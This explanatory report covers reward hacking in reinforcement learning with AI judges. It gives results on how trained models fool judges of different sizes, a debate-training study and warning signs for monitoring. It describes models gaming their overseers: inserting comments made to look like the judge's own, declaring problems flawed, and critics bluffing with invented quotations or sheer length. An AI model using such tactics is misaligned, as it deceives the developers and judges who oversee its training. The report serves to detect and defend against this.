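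The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
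| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

The fooled fraction measures how much the trained model has learned to fool the judge. It is the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. It rose 31 points out of a possible 84, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37.

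The wrong answers that judges accepted mostly contained ordinary-looking mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The strongest judge accepted a solution that found all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

### Judge skill or the gap to the trained model

A developer choosing a judge would want to know whether to look for high skill or a large lead over the model in training. Before training began, Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gap between judge and model compares this skill with the trained model's accuracy.

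In one planned comparison, the smaller model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger model against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its model in both size and skill, but its fooled fraction passed one half 3.5 times sooner and levelled off at 0.82 rather than 0.41. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the gap were what protects a judge. A second planned comparison had a result in the same direction.

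Across all twelve combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be less deeply fooled. The correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), compared with −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) for the gap. Twelve combinations can't establish that the judge's skill matters and the gap doesn't, and the interval for the difference between the correlations reaches zero. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the trained model's accuracy, and there were only two trained models, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together.

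The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the model in training, the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than the model it was judging, but it solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%) and came from a different model family. The comparison judge already had a fooled fraction of 0.97, so a weaker judge's could have been at most 0.03 higher.

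Even within this study, AUC only roughly predicted how well a judge would resist being fooled. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge started with nearly the same AUC, 0.84 and 0.83, but ended with fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.85. A developer choosing a judge can use AUC to discard poor candidates, but has to monitor the training run to find out how well the chosen one resists being fooled.

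### Accuracy that only seems to rise

During training, a developer sees the answers that the model produces for practice. In eleven of Wang's twelve combinations, these answers became more accurate for a while, but mostly not because the model had learned. A model picks its words partly at random when it practises, so it sometimes makes a mistake that it would avoid if it always chose the most likely word. Training led the larger model to make fewer of these mistakes. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy had risen by 23 points when it chose words partly at random, but by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always chose the most likely word.

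Accuracy can stay flat during training even when the judge is not at fault. Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had held back its progress. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have had little to learn from such short training whatever the reward. A developer can use a short run like this, on questions with known answers, to check whether the model would have improved with an accurate reward.

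### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested whether a critic can protect the judge during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model is trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. This setup is one stage of a chain in which each generation of AI oversees the next.

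In the ordinary version, the model solves a problem, the judge votes eight times on whether the answer is right, and the reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a critic argues that the solution is wrong before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell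 when to stop training.

The methods the model discovered without a critic were blatant. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In debate training, the critic can hack the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's statements kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar 2026 experiment with smaller models, Wells and colleagues found that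 the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

When the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it earned more reward by objecting. Reward also trained solvers to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and they ended up about as accurate as the other solvers. This is encouraging, but training can override a prompt much more easily than a goal that an AI has learned.

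The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its accuracy then fell faster, and a rebuttal from the solver made up for part of the loss. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training. The critic facing the weakened judge often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

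In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic, so a developer who adds a ready-made critic to a training run may not get the protection that Kenton and colleagues observed. Their results also come from problems with a single correct answer, and nobody yet knows how well debate training works where persuasion is harder to tell from sound reasoning.

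### Warning signs

Several of the changes in these experiments are visible to anyone who keeps records:

- The judge accepts more answers, but accuracy on separate questions with known answers stays flat or falls.
- The AI's answers address the judge, announce a verdict or dismiss the question as flawed.
- The judge's reasons become shorter, or repeat the AI's steps without checking them.
- The critic wins nearly every debate, writes more and more, or quotes words that aren't in the answer.
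- The verdict changes when two options swap places.

The first sign is the most reliable, because an AI can hack a judge without producing anything strange. In Wang's comparison, the wrong answers that the judge newly accepted were about as long as the other wrong answers and contained no odd strings of text. A developer who only read through answers looking for tricks would probably have missed them.

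To track the judge's accuracy, someone has to establish whether the answers in a random sample of those it accepts are correct. Suppose 5% of accepted answers are wrong when training starts, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. If the developer checks 200 accepted answers and raises the alarm at 19 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is less than 1% when the error rate is still 5%, and the chance of detecting a rise to 15% is about 99%. At ten minutes per answer, each round of checking takes about 33 hours.

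The sample has to come from the AI's latest answers, because answers from before training can't show habits the AI learned during it. The developer also has to keep the results out of the training reward. Otherwise, the AI can learn to please whoever does the checking, and the sample is no longer an independent measure. A hospital that only uses the AI has a similar problem whenever the vendor updates it, and should repeat its tests on the new version before relying on the old results.
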